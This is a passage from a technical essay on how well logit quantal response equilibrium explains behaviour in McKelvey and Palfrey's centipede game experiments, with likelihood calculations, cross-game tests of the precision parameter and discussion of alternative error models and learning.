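The first mover takes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βg)), where β is precision and g is the gain from passing in dollars. At a β of 0.5, the gain is $1.03, but the player responds to it weakly and the product βg is only about 0.5. At a β of 3, the player responds more strongly, but opponents take so often that the gain falls to 33 cents and the product is about 1.0. The product peaks at 1.18, when β is about 2.1 and the gain is about 55 cents, so the take probability never falls below .235. A take probability of 5 percent would require a product of about 2.9.

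The model correctly predicts that first movers will usually pass, but no value of β predicts passing as often as in the 1992 experiment, where 7 percent of first movers took at node 1.

The limit depends on the logit rule as well as on the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues also solve the four-move game with a version of Luce's rule that raises each expected payoff to a power before comparing them. Choices then depend on the ratio of the two payoffs instead of their difference, so the small sums at the start of the game no longer weaken the players' responses. With an exponent of 1.16, the take probabilities at the four nodes are .16, .27, .37 and .69. With an exponent of 2, the probability at node 1 falls to about .06.

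The two rules also produce different patterns across nodes. In their chart for the Luce rule, taking is least likely at node 1 at every positive precision. Under the logit rule, taking is slightly less likely at node 2 than at node 1 when β is between about 0.5 and 1.3, as the row for β = 1 shows. When β is very low, taking is least likely at node 3, because the prospect of $6.40 makes passing most attractive there. McKelvey and Palfrey observed a steady rise in taking from the first node to the last. The logit model reproduces this rise only when β is above about 1.3 or in a narrow band around 0.5.

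A single β also has to produce all four take probabilities. For example, a β of 0.7 gives a take probability of .754 at node 4, but it also gives .400 at node 3, .325 at node 2 and .335 at node 1. Goeree and colleagues use this point to answer the complaint that QRE can fit anything. If take probabilities are plotted against precision, a perfect fit would require the observed rates at all four nodes to lie on their curves at the same precision.

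### Two more moves

The last four nodes of the six-move game are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four, so their take probabilities at any β are those of the four-move game at 4β. Only the first two nodes need new calculations. In the table, β doubles from row to row.

| β (per dollar) | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 |
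| 0.25 | .348 | .294 | .296 | .278 | .465 | .832 |
| 0.5 | .250 | .248 | .236 | .376 | .762 | .961 |
| 1 | .246 | .235 | .373 | .759 | .959 | .998 |
| 2 | .235 | .373 | .759 | .959 | .998 | over .999 |
| 4 | .373 | .759 | .959 | .998 | over .999 | over .999 |
| 8 | .759 | .959 | .998 | over .999 | over .999 | over .999 |

As a check, setting β to 0.61 gives .236, .252, .240, .479, .843 and .980, all within .001 of McKelvey and Palfrey's published predictions.

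The lowest probability of taking at node 1 is .234, almost the same as in the four-move game. The curve now has two low points, near β = 0.7 and β = 2.1, and rises only to .252 between them. For β from 0.5 to 2.5, the model predicts that roughly a quarter of first movers will take at node 1. Their choices there are therefore of little use for estimating β, which has to be estimated mainly from the later nodes. The observed rate of under 1 percent is even further from the prediction than in the four-move game.

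At low precision, the six-move game's final prizes, which are four times as large as the four-move game's, encourage more passing at the start. When β is 0.5, the probability of taking at node 1 is .250 with six moves and .374 with four. But when β is 2, the two games give practically the same probabilities for nodes 1 to 4, and in both games taking becomes the more likely action at node 1 when β reaches about 5.06.

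The larger prizes also make a late mistake more expensive, since passing at node 6 costs the second mover $6.40, four times the cost of passing at the last node of the four-move game. At a β of 2, players hardly ever pass at nodes 5 and 6. If the second mover passes at node 4, the first mover therefore almost certainly takes $6.40 at node 5, the same amount the first mover gets after that pass in the four-move game. So the two extra moves make no practical difference to decisions at nodes 1 through 4.

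Shorter games show the same diminishing effect. The last two nodes of the four-move game amount to a two-move game with larger payoffs, so the lowest possible take probability at node 3 equals the lowest at the start of a two-move game. This minimum starting probability is .385 with two moves, .269 with three and .235 with four, and the fifth and sixth moves together lower it by only about .001. As long as the pot starts at 50 cents and doubles with every pass, lengthening the game further does little to bring the prediction closer to the observed rate.

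### How fast the pot grows

The rate at which the pot grows matters far more than the number of moves. Consider the player who moves just before the last node. Let *L* be the amount this player loses by passing if the opponent then takes, and *G* the amount gained if the opponent passes. Passing is the better action if the opponent's take probability is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). The last mover, who loses *D* by passing, takes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β*D*)). Setting the two equal shows that passing is better at the node before last whenever

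β < ln(*G*/*L*) / *D*.

In the four-move game, *G* is $4.80, *L* is $0.80 and *D* is $1.60, so the threshold for node 3 is 1.12. In Rosenthal's ten-node game, the amounts are 2, 1 and 1 units, so the threshold under the logit rule would be ln 2, or about 0.69 per unit. If *G* is no larger than *L*, ln(*G*/*L*) is zero or negative, and passing is never better than taking at that node, however noisy the players are.

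Blavatskyy (2015), in *Behavior in the Centipede Game*, studies a game with *G* exactly equal to *L*. Payoffs grow by small, constant steps until the last player can take 101 units or pass and receive 100. One node earlier, the other player can take 99 or pass, which yields 98 if the last player takes and 100 if the last player passes. The last player takes more than half the time, so passing at the earlier node is worth less than 99 on average.

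The argument extends to every earlier node. If taking is more likely than passing at all later nodes, a player who can take *u* now expects at most *u* from passing. The possible gains get larger further into the game, but the chances of reaching them shrink at least as fast. With a β of 1.6 per unit, the probability of taking is .832 at the last node, .743 at the second-to-last and .700 at the third-to-last. It continues to fall towards the start but never goes below one half.

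To make passing the usual choice in this game, Blavatskyy has to add another departure from standard theory, in which players give too much weight to unlikely outcomes. They then overweight the small chance of getting far into the game, which makes passing more attractive. With the degree of overweighting that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles, the model with both noise and overweighting predicts that players almost always pass until the last 10 or 20 nodes. Without noise, overweighting would not change the standard prediction, because players would face no uncertainty at any node.

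The prediction depends heavily on how fast the piles grow. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, the piles start at 40 and 10 cents and double with each pass. A player who passes at node 3 stands to gain six times as much as they risk, and the lowest take probability at node 1, at any precision, is .235. If the piles grow by half instead, the possible gain is only twice the possible loss, and the lowest take probability at node 1 rises to about .466. The first mover then takes almost half the time even at the precision most favourable to passing. If the piles triple, the gain is 32 times the loss, and the lowest take probability at node 1 falls to about .001.

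Experiments with different payoffs agree with the direction of this prediction. Iriberri and colleagues had subjects play sixteen six-move centipede games in which the total payoff rose, stayed constant, fell or varied irregularly. Subjects stayed close to the subgame perfect equilibrium in games that offered little reason to pass, including those with a constant or falling total, and departed from it systematically in games designed to encourage passing. Any theory in which players weigh the possible gain from passing against the risk that the opponent takes next would predict the same direction, so this pattern is not evidence for QRE in particular.

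## Estimating precision from the 1992 data

The theory doesn't specify how precise players are, so McKelvey and Palfrey had to estimate β from their subjects' choices. They used maximum likelihood, which means they chose the β that makes the observed choices most probable under the model.

### The likelihood of the observed choices

Subjects in the 281 four-move games made 760 choices between taking and passing.

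| Node | Takes | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 261 |
| 2 | 100 | 161 |
| 3 | 104 | 57 |
| 4 | 43 | 14 |

For any given β, the AQRE gives a take probability *t* at each node. A game that ends with a take at node 2 then has probability (1 − *t*₁)*t*₂. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the games. It is an extremely small number, so statisticians work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over the nodes:

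log *L*(β) = Σ [takes × ln *t* + passes × ln(1 − *t*)].

The log-likelihood is always negative here, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. If it rises by one point, the observed choices are about 2.7 times as probable.

At β = 1.7, for example, the take probability at node 1 is .246, so that node contributes 20 ln .246 + 261 ln .754, or about −101.7. The next table gives each node's contribution at several values of β. The last row uses the observed take rates instead of the model's predictions, which gives the best possible fit with one fixed probability per node.

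| β (per dollar) | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −194.8 | −180.9 | −111.6 | −39.5 | −526.8 |
| 1 | −116.0 | −180.5 | −115.3 | −32.9 | −444.7 |
| 1.7 | −101.7 | −176.3 | −105.2 | −41.7 | −424.9 |
| 3 | −108.7 | −199.0 | −144.9 | −67.7 | −520.2 |
| 5 | −191.3 | −323.1 | −230.4 | −112.0 | −856.8 |
| Observed rates | −72.1 | −173.7 | −104.6 | −31.8 | −382.3 |

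Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that a logit equilibrium gives every action some probability at any finite precision, so no observation can make the likelihood zero. Standard theory, by contrast, predicts a take at node 1 with certainty, so any one of the 261 passes observed there in the experiment is enough to make its likelihood zero.

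### Why a high precision fits badly

The log-likelihood falls steeply once β is too high. A β only slightly above 3 fits worse than the assumption that everyone tosses a coin.

The last node shows why. Passing there costs the second mover $1.60 for certain. The model gives a pass a probability of about 1 in 16 when β is 1.7, about 1 in 120 when β is 3, and about 1 in 3,000 when β is 5. But 14 of the 57 second movers who reached node 4 passed. Those passes lower the log-likelihood by 39 points when β is 1.7 and by 112 points when β is 5. A higher β also makes the 43 takes at that node more probable, but each already has a probability of .938 when β is 1.7, so together they can add at most 2.7 points.

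A pass at node 4 reduces the fit of a high-precision model more than any other single observation, but passes are much more common at the earlier nodes. Of the 432 points lost when β goes from 1.7 to 5, node 4 accounts for 70 and node 2 for 147. If second movers almost never pass at node 4, first movers have little reason to pass at node 3, and second movers have little to gain by passing at node 2. The model can then explain the 161 passes at node 2 only as mistakes.

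The take rates at the four nodes also imply different values of β. The rate at node 4 implies a β of 0.70, while the rate at node 3 implies about 1.6. The rate at node 2 implies about 2.0, although a value near 0.5 would also produce it. No β reproduces the rate at node 1, but about 2.1 comes closest. The estimate of 1.70 is a compromise between these values. Without node 4, it would be just under 1.9.

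### McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted each game length separately and also fitted the noisy Nash model for comparison. Their 2015 erratum corrected figures for a version with altruists and left the estimates below unchanged.

| | Four moves | Six moves |
|---|---|---|
| AQRE: β per dollar | 1.70 | 0.61 |
| Interval for β | 1.54 to 1.87 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| AQRE: log-likelihood | −424.93 | −534.03 |
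| Noisy Nash: probability of Nash play | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy Nash: log-likelihood | −527.02 | −797.02 |

The two intervals for β are far apart, which is a problem for the idea that precision is a stable trait of the players.

The six-move log-likelihood also supports the corrected take rate at node 5. With 71 takes at that node and a β of 0.61, the log-likelihood is −534.06, almost exactly the published figure. With the misprinted rate of .527, it would be about −568.

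The best-fitting noisy Nash model is pure coin tossing in both games. If players follow the Nash strategy with probability γ and otherwise toss a coin, they take with probability (1 + γ)/2 at every node. That is never below one half, and only 267 of the 760 choices in the four-move game and 277 of the 1,149 in the six-move game were takes. Any weight on the Nash strategy therefore makes the fit worse. (Coin tossing should give log-likelihoods of −526.8 and −796.4. The published figures are slightly lower, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

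AQRE beats the noisy Nash model by 102 log-likelihood points in the four-move game and 263 in the six-move game, but the noisy Nash model amounts to a coin flip and is easy to beat. A harder benchmark is a model that uses each game's average take rate as the take probability at every node. It has one parameter, like AQRE, and its log-likelihood is −492.7 with four moves and −634.6 with six. AQRE is still better by 68 and 101 points, so it captures some of the real variation in taking from node to node.

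AQRE also falls well short of the best possible fit. A model that predicted the observed rate at each node would have a log-likelihood of −382.3 in the four-move game and −423.7 in the six-move game. In both games, AQRE achieves about 70 percent of the possible improvement over coin tossing. The remaining gaps of 43 and 110 points are too large to attribute to chance if the choices were independent, because chance would then produce a gap of more than 4 points in the four-move game, or more than 6 in the six-move game, less than 5 percent of the time.

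### Where the predictions go wrong

The next table compares the observed take rates with the AQRE predictions at the estimated β.

| Node | Four moves: observed | Four moves: AQRE | Six moves: observed | Six moves: AQRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .071 | .246 | .007 | .236 |
| 2 | .383 | .315 | .065 | .252 |
| 3 | .644 | .683 | .215 | .240 |
| 4 | .754 | .938 | .527 | .478 |
| 5 | – | – | .732 | .842 |
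| 6 | – | – | .846 | .980 |

In the four-move game, the model reproduces the steady rise in taking and comes close to the observed rates at nodes 2 and 3. In the six-move game, it correctly predicts that taking becomes common from node 4 onwards, but its predictions hardly change over the first three nodes, where the observed rate rose from under 1 percent to over 21 percent.

The model predicts too much taking at both the first and last nodes. At the first node, it predicts 69 takes in the four-move game, where there were 20, and 66 in the six-move game, where there were 2. At the last node, it predicts between three and four passes in the four-move game, where there were 14, and fewer than one in the six-move game, where there were 4.

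In the four-move game, the first node accounts for about 30 of the 43 points between AQRE and the best possible fit, and the last node for another 10. In the six-move game, the first two nodes account for 100 of the 110 points.

Changing β can't correct the error at the first node, because the predicted take probability there never falls below about .235 in either game. In the four-move game, setting β to 2.1 to reach that minimum would recover only about 3 of the 30 points lost at node 1. It would also raise the predicted take probability at node 4 to .966, further from the observed .754. A lower β would improve the prediction at node 4 but worsen the one at node 1.

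McKelvey and Palfrey concluded in 1998 that the AQRE model can account for behaviour that economists had previously explained by altruism. That conclusion fits reasonably well with the passing at node 2 and the shift towards taking later in the four-move game. It overstates what the model explains at the opening moves, where subjects passed much more reliably than the model allows, and at the last node, where about a quarter of them gave up $1.60 by passing.

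### The link between nodes 3 and 4

The model's good prediction at node 3 of the four-move game depends on its poor prediction at node 4. It predicts that second movers take 93.8 percent of the time at node 4, which makes taking the better action at node 3 by 45 cents. In the experiment they took only 75.4 percent of the time, which made passing better by about 58 cents. If the model had used the observed rate at node 4, it would have predicted that fewer than half of first movers take at node 3, whatever the value of β, while 64 percent actually did.

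Bland and Turocy describe a second way of estimating β that makes this visible. Their empirical payoff approach calculates each action's expected payoff from the observed choice frequencies instead of the model's predictions, then finds the β at which noisy responses to those payoffs best fit the data. If players are in a quantal response equilibrium, both methods should give the same answer in a large enough sample. Bland and Turocy show that the answers can differ sharply in real data, even when play is close to an equilibrium. In the last four rounds of Ochs's matching pennies experiment, the usual method estimated perfect Nash play, while the empirical payoff approach estimated that players chose between their two actions with equal probability.

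The empirical payoff approach, applied node by node to the four-move centipede data, gives a β of about 1.26 and a log-likelihood of about −457, which is 32 points worse than the standard estimate. Most of the loss is at node 3, where the predicted take rate falls to .33. The standard estimate fits better because it attributes to first movers a wrong expectation about node 4 that makes their behaviour at node 3 look sensible. This is awkward for quantal response equilibrium, which assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's mistakes.

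### How much depends on the logit rule

The errors at the two ends come partly from the logit rule, which makes choices more precise as the stakes double from node to node. Luce's rule doesn't have this effect, because its choice probabilities depend on the ratio of payoffs.

With the exponent of 1.16 that Goeree and colleagues estimated from both game lengths together, the Luce rule gives a log-likelihood of about −426 in the four-move game. The logit model, with β fitted to that game alone, gives practically the same value, −424.9. The Luce rule comes much closer to the data than the logit model at nodes 1 and 4, but it predicts a take rate of only .37 at node 3, where the observed rate was .644. The total log-likelihood therefore doesn't distinguish the two rules in this game, although their predictions differ widely at three of the four nodes.

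### Repeated play by the same people

The published intervals for β look narrow. At either end of the four-move interval, the log-likelihood is only about 1.5 points below its maximum, whereas a conventional 95 percent interval allows a fall of 1.92. Small samples can give much less exact estimates. In a simulation by Turocy, players with a true precision of 1.5 played 50 rounds of Ochs's matching pennies game. Over 100 such samples, the estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2.

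The centipede data contain many more choices, but only 58 subjects played the 281 four-move games, and the likelihood formula treats every choice as if it came from a different person. Westveld and Hoff (2018) tested this assumption in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* by reshuffling the players within each session 1,000 times. No reshuffling produced differences between players as large as those in the real data. Ten games by the same person therefore provide less information about β than ten games by different people, so the published intervals are too narrow.

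Westveld and Hoff also found that games ended about 0.07 of a node earlier with each repetition, a steeper decline than in any of 1,000 reshufflings of the order in which the games were played. When they let precision change from game to game, the log-likelihood rose from −424.9 to −417.8, which is a clear improvement but leaves most of the misfit.

Also giving first and second movers different precisions improved the fit much more, to −380.2. The estimated precision was about three times as high for first movers (3.3 per dollar) as for second movers (1.1), and both rose by about 3 percent with each game. Halfway through a session, these estimates imply take probabilities of about .07, .35, .67 and .89 at the four nodes. The error at node 1 disappears because very precise first movers respond strongly to the gain from passing, while noisy second movers keep that gain large. The minimum of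 .235 applies only when all players share the same β.

There is no obvious reason for such a difference in precision. The experimenters assigned subjects to the two roles at random, so first movers should have been no better at comparing payoffs than second movers. The second β may therefore be making up for something the model leaves out. Even with the second β, the model predicts a take rate of .89 at the last node, compared with an observed rate of .754. Westveld and Hoff suggested that some second movers might be altruists.

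## Whether one precision carries over to other stakes, lengths and players

If β measures how carefully people compare payoffs, a value estimated in one experiment should predict behaviour in another. If β has to change with every game, it only summarises each data set. The 1992 experiment allows a direct check because McKelvey and Palfrey varied both the stakes and the length of the game.

### Larger stakes

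The logit rule multiplies β by the difference in expected payoff, so multiplying every payoff by *k* has the same effect as multiplying β by *k*.

One of the 1992 sessions used the four-move game with every payoff quadrupled. The first mover could take $1.60 at node 1, and the largest prize was $25.60. If subjects had the precision estimated at ordinary stakes, 1.70 per dollar, they should have behaved like players of the original game with a β of 6.80. The predicted probabilities of taking at the four nodes are then .674, .933, .996 and over .999.

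According to EconPort, 15 percent of the session's 100 games ended at node 1. The model predicts 67 percent, which is further off than the 50 percent expected if players chose by coin toss.

Refitting β doesn't fully fix this, because the predicted take probability at node 1 can't fall below .235, whatever the stakes. To keep that prediction at .246, as in the original game, β would have to fall to 0.425 per dollar, exactly cancelling the increase in payoffs.

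The take rate at node 1 rose from 7 to 15 percent. But only ten first movers made those 100 choices, so one person who took every time could account for most of the increase.

Luce's rule depends only on the ratios of payoffs, so it predicts no effect of stakes. With the exponent that Goeree and colleagues estimated from the ordinary sessions, it gives a take probability of .16 at node 1 for any multiple of the payoffs. That is very close to the high-stakes result, but partly by luck, since the rule predicts more than twice the observed rate at ordinary stakes.

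Two experiments on the constant-sum centipede game, in which the pot never grows, differ more widely in stakes. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey used a pot of $3.20. Kawagoe and Takizawa ran the same six-move game at two Japanese universities in 2009 with a pot of 3,200 yen, then worth about $32. In the first round of the American experiment, 28 percent of pairs ended the game at node 1, and the best-fitting β was 0.71 per dollar. With that β and ten times the stakes, the model predicts that 94 percent of first movers end the game at node 1, but in Japan only 34 percent did. The Japanese estimate of β is 0.001 per yen, or about 0.1 per dollar, so β fell by roughly the same factor as the stakes rose.

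The subjects in these two experiments differed in more than the size of the pot. In 2003, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues isolated the effect of stakes better, using a three-player game with nine moves. One version stated the payoffs in dollars and the other in cents. Because the dollar version paid out only half of what subjects earned in the selected rounds, its stakes were effectively fifty times as high. In the first round, 6 of 20 groups ended the game at node 1 in the dollar version, compared with 1 of 20 in the cents version. Cox and James also report earlier unravelling with higher stakes in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*.

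People seem to take earlier when more money is at stake, but the effect is far weaker than a fixed β implies. Studies of other games have also had trouble with a fixed β. Haile and colleagues list several that estimated a new β for each treatment, one that formally tested a fixed error distribution and rejected it, and others suggesting that the errors grow with the scale of the payoffs. But in the price-setting experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, predictions made with a β from a different game came within about ten units of average prices.

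### Longer games

The six-move game provides a second test of β = 1.70, this time at the original stakes.

| Node | Observed | β = 1.70, from the four-move game | β = 0.61, fitted to this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .007 | .241 | .236 |
| 2 | .065 | .307 | .252 |
| 3 | .215 | .674 | .240 |
| 4 | .527 | .933 | .478 |
| 5 | .732 | .996 | .842 |
| 6 | .846 | over .999 | .980 |

With the four-move β, the log-likelihood is about −904, which is 370 points worse than the fitted model and over 100 worse than coin tossing. The largest errors are in the middle of the game. At node 3, the model predicts that two thirds of first movers take, but about a fifth did. At node 5, it predicts that about 1 in 230 pass, but more than a quarter did.

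Applying the six-move estimate to the four-move data worsens the fit less than the reverse. The six-move estimate of 0.61 gives a log-likelihood of about −466 on the four-move data, compared with −425 for the fitted value and −527 for coin tossing. The loss is smaller because a β that is too low makes the predictions vague, while one that is too high gives common choices a probability near zero. The best single value for both games is about 0.65, which lowers the combined log-likelihood by about 40 points compared with fitting them separately.

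This failure is related to the one at high stakes, because the last four nodes of the six-move game repeat the four-move game at quadruple stakes. If people responded only to relative payoffs, they would behave the same way in both, and the estimated β would drop to a quarter of 1.70, or about 0.43. If they responded to absolute payoffs, as the logit rule assumes, β would stay at 1.70. The estimate of 0.61 is much closer to 0.43.

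### When the best fit is coin tossing

Kawagoe and Takizawa estimated β from the first round of several experiments, which removes the effect of experience and makes the games easier to compare. The table shows their estimates converted from yen at the exchange rate they give.

| Game | First-round games | β per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Growing pot, four moves (1992) | 29 | 1.23 |
| Growing pot, six moves (1992) | 29 | 0.50 |
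| Growing pot, six moves (Japan, 2009) | 44 | about 0.4 |
| Constant pot, six moves (1996) | 29 | 0.71 |
| Constant pot, six moves (Japan, 2009) | 44 | about 0.1 |
| Constant pot, ten moves (1996) | 59 | 0 |
| Three players, low stakes (2003) | 20 | 0 |
| Three players, high stakes (2003) | 20 | 0 |

The two estimates for the six-move growing pot agree well, though the experiments took place some 17 years apart in different countries. The stakes were about the same. The model still fits the Japanese data badly. It predicts that 19 percent of games end at node 5, but 57 percent did. Hu and colleagues' 2025 estimate, about 0.75 per dollar, is also in this range.

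The zeros are odd because payoffs have no influence on players' choices at β = 0, yet Kawagoe and Takizawa describe play in all three of these games as close to the subgame perfect equilibrium. They attribute the zeros to the games that continued to later nodes.

That explanation works in the ten-move game. The players start with an even split of $3.20, and each pass cuts the smaller share by about a quarter. Against an opponent who chooses at random, taking earns more than passing on average at every node, by 10 cents at node 1, 61 cents at node 2 and 98 cents or more after that. Any small increase in β above zero therefore raises every take probability above one half. But subjects took in only 59 of their 140 choices, or 42%.

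Near β = 0, each choice affects the log-likelihood in proportion to the payoff difference at that node, so late passes count heavily. Four of the 59 pairs passed at node 5, where taking was better by about $1.46. If those four had taken instead, the best-fitting β would have been positive. With the actual choices, the fit would improve if β could go below zero, which would mean that players preferred worse actions. The estimate is zero because that is the lowest value allowed.

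Random play also ends long games early. If everyone tosses a coin, seven games in eight end by node 3, and in the experiment 52 of 59 did. It is therefore hard to tell from when games end whether players are precise or random, and the estimate of precision depends on the few games that continue past node 3.

In the three-player games, by contrast, first-round play was not close to equilibrium. Subjects passed in 54 of 74 choices at high stakes and in 70 of 90 at low stakes, which is more passing than random play would produce. In each version one group also reached node 9, so someone had passed at node 8, when the pot had already grown many times over. A β low enough to make that pass plausible leaves players almost indifferent at the early nodes, where the sums are tiny by comparison, so the model can't explain why they passed so often there.

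An estimate of zero in these data therefore shows that no positive β could reconcile what the subjects did at small stakes with what a few of them did at large ones, and it doesn't measure how carefully they thought.

### Experience

McKelvey and Palfrey originally suggested that players would estimate payoffs more accurately as they gained experience, so precision (β) should rise with practice. Westveld and Hoff found that it rose by about 3 percent per game in the 1992 four-move data. At that rate, precision would increase roughly thirtyfold over 100 games, and their model then predicts that practically every game would end at node 1.

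Subjects in Nagel and Tang's experiment played 100 rounds and showed no sign of this. The game had twelve moves and subjects chose in advance when to take, so the result doesn't refute the estimate for the four-move game. But it does make a constant rate of improvement over 100 rounds look doubtful.

People also differ widely around the average. Westveld and Hoff estimated a separate precision and learning rate for each subject. The estimated learning rate was positive for 22 of the 29 first movers but only 13 of the 29 second movers, and the average rate for each role could plausibly have been zero.

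In *An Experimental Study of Constant-sum Centipede Games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey started from a simpler model in which everyone always takes, then allowed for departures from that rule. One version included learning. According to Kawagoe and Takizawa, QRE fitted better than the learning model in eight of the nine sessions.

Rapoport and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their three-player game, in which subjects moved towards equilibrium over 60 rounds. In their learning models, the probability of taking at each node changes after every round based on how earlier games ended. One version uses the outcomes of all five games played at the same time, and the other uses only the player's own game, which is all that subjects could see. The own-game version fitted better in every session, and both outperformed AQRE. If subjects' behaviour depends on the games they happen to have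 played, they can't all have the accurate expectations that QRE assumes, at least while they are learning.

Cox and James repeated the original design and also changed the payoffs. Games ended earlier when the player who didn't take got nothing, which is the direction QRE predicts. In the four-move game, a first mover who passes at node 3 would then lose $1.60 instead of $0.80 if the second mover takes. If the second mover also got nothing after passing at node 4, taking would become the better action at node 3 once β exceeded 0.34 per dollar, compared with 1.12 in the original game. Other theories in which players weigh the risk of passing predict the same direction.

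### Chess players

Chess players are practised at looking ahead, so one might expect them to have a high β. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested them in 2009, both at tournaments and in the laboratory. Grandmasters playing each other took at the first node every time. Among weaker players, those with higher chess ratings did so more often. Chess players passed more when they faced students.

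That last result is what QRE predicts when players differ in precision and know it. Suppose a first mover who never errs plays the four-move game against a second mover with a lower β. The second mover's choice at node 2 is then between $0.80 and $0.40, because the first mover will certainly take at node 3. The first mover should take at node 1 only if the second mover takes at node 2 with a probability above 6/7, which requires

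β > ln 6 / 0.40 ≈ 4.5.

Against a second mover with a β of 1.70, a perfectly precise first mover always passes at node 1. If the second mover's β is below about 1.1, the first mover also passes at node 3, and passing at node 1 is even better. A high rate of passing can therefore mean that a player is imprecise, or that the player is precise but expects an imprecise opponent.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, obtained very different results with world-class chess players, who played the centipede game much as students do. They also had the players compete in Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. Winning requires working backwards from 100 and doesn't depend on trusting the opponent to make mistakes. Many of the chess players did this well, and the best at it rarely took at the first node of the centipede game.

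These results are hard to reconcile if chess skill gives a person a fixed β and everyone knows it. They are less surprising if players' expectations of each other differed between the experiments. Kawagoe and Takizawa also question whether chess measures backward induction, because experts lose much of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Neither experiment measured beliefs separately from precision, so neither shows how much β varies from person to person.

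### Can QRE fit anything?

If β can change with the stakes, the length of the game and the players, the theory may rule out little. Haile and colleagues proved that it rules out almost nothing in a single one-shot game unless the theorist places restrictions on the payoff disturbances.

Their theorem assumes a game with finitely many players and actions and known payoffs. Each player sees each action's expected payoff plus a random disturbance with a mean of zero, and picks the action that looks best. Players correctly anticipate how likely others are to choose each action. Under these assumptions, any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is a QRE for some distribution of the disturbances.

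This remains true if the disturbances must be independent across a player's actions but can have different distributions, or if they must have the same distribution but can be correlated. Imposing both restrictions at once, as the logit rule does, gives the theory content.

The proof begins by fixing everyone's choice probabilities at the observed values. This turns each expected payoff into a known number, so the game splits into a separate decision problem for each player. The last step is to find disturbances that produce the observed choices in each problem.

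The theorem covers games in which everyone moves at once, but the same construction works at a single node of the centipede game. At node 3 of the four-move game, passing was worth about 58 cents more than taking, given what second movers actually did at node 4. Yet 104 of the 161 first movers who got there (64.6 percent) took. Suppose passing looks exactly as good as it is, while taking looks 87 cents better than it is with probability .646 and $1.59 worse with probability .354. These errors average zero. Because 87 cents is more than 58, a first mover takes whenever the error is positive, which is 64.6 percent of the time.

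The errors can have identical distributions if they are correlated. Suppose the error for passing is uniform between −$1 and $1, and the error for taking is the same number plus 70.8 cents, with $2 subtracted if the result exceeds $1. The error for taking is then also uniform between −$1 and $1, but it exceeds the error for passing by 70.8 cents with probability .646, which again reproduces the data.

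Neither story is a believable account of how people make mistakes, and a good fit in one game is evidence for QRE only to the extent that the assumptions about errors are believable and rule out other outcomes. Haile and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem isn't a criticism of QRE. They recommend working out the full range of behaviour that a given version allows before judging its fit. In the centipede game, the logit version allows only a single curve of predictions, and the data don't fall on that curve.

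### What can be tested without the logit rule

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey introduced regular QRE in 2005 in reply to an early draft of the theorem. Regular QRE restricts the response function directly, and one of its conditions is that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. Researchers can check this condition within a single game, without a value of β.

The 1992 data fail this check at node 3 of the four-move game, where most first movers took even though passing paid more on average. Changing β or replacing the logit curve with another regular one can't fix this. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the value of passing at node 3 is estimated from only 57 choices at node 4. If six more of those choices had been takes, taking would have been the better action at node 3.

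Haile and colleagues propose another test that compares games. It assumes that the distribution of disturbances stays the same when payoffs change, without specifying its shape. With two actions, this implies that players do not choose an action less often when its expected advantage increases. The next table applies the test to the first four nodes of the two 1992 games, using the observed choices at all later nodes to calculate the gain from passing.

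| Node | Four moves: gain from passing | Four moves: take probability | Six moves: gain from passing | Six moves: take probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.79 | .071 | $2.49 | .007 |
| 2 | $0.45 | .383 | $2.22 | .065 |
| 3 | $0.58 | .646 | $1.88 | .215 |
| 4 | −$1.60 | .754 | $1.14 | .527 |

At every one of these nodes, passing was worth more in the six-move game, and subjects took less often there. QRE correctly predicts the direction of this difference, but the logit version with a single β fails badly on the same data because it gets the size wrong. Predicting the direction is a weak test, since any theory in which people pass more when passing pays more would satisfy it.

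### Letting the game determine the precision

Olivier Compte argues in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) that the precision β depends on how hard a particular game is to learn, so he sees no reason to expect the same β in every game. He proposes a way to calculate β from the game alone.

The procedure starts with precision β = 0 and everyone choosing at random. Players calculate expected payoffs from the current choice probabilities and respond with the logit rule, which gives new probabilities, and they keep responding to each new set. If play settles down, and returns to the same point after a small disturbance, players can learn from experience and become a little more precise, so β goes up by a small step and the process repeats. It stops when a further increase would make play unstable, since players can't refine their estimates of payoffs that keep changing. The last stable β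 and its choice probabilities are the limit QRE.

In some games play remains stable at every β, and the procedure ends in a Nash equilibrium. In Compte's centipede games, the procedure stops well short of equilibrium. He treats the game as a single choice of when to exit. In one example there are 100 possible dates, the pot grows by a constant amount at each date, and the player who exits first gets 70 percent of it. Play is stable up to a β of 0.30, where the most common exit date is 42.

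Above that, the best response cycles. At β = 0.5 it moves from date 58 to 52, 45, 39, 34, 29 and 25, then jumps back to 58. Exits get earlier because each player gains by exiting slightly before the other. But early exits leave so little money to share that players lose little by waiting, so late exits become common again and waiting becomes profitable. Play becomes stable again only at a β of about 30, when players exit almost immediately, and players whose precision rises gradually from zero would never reach that point.

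Under this approach, multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes the limit value of β but not the predicted behaviour. Quadrupling the stakes should therefore have no effect, which is closer to what happened in 1992 than the jump to 67 percent that a fixed β predicts. Compte cites an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in 2000 on two-player, two-action games, where rescaling payoffs also made little difference. The predictions also barely change with the number of nodes, as long as the pot grows by the same total factor. This matches the similarity between the 1992 six-move data and Nagel and Tang's twelve-move data.

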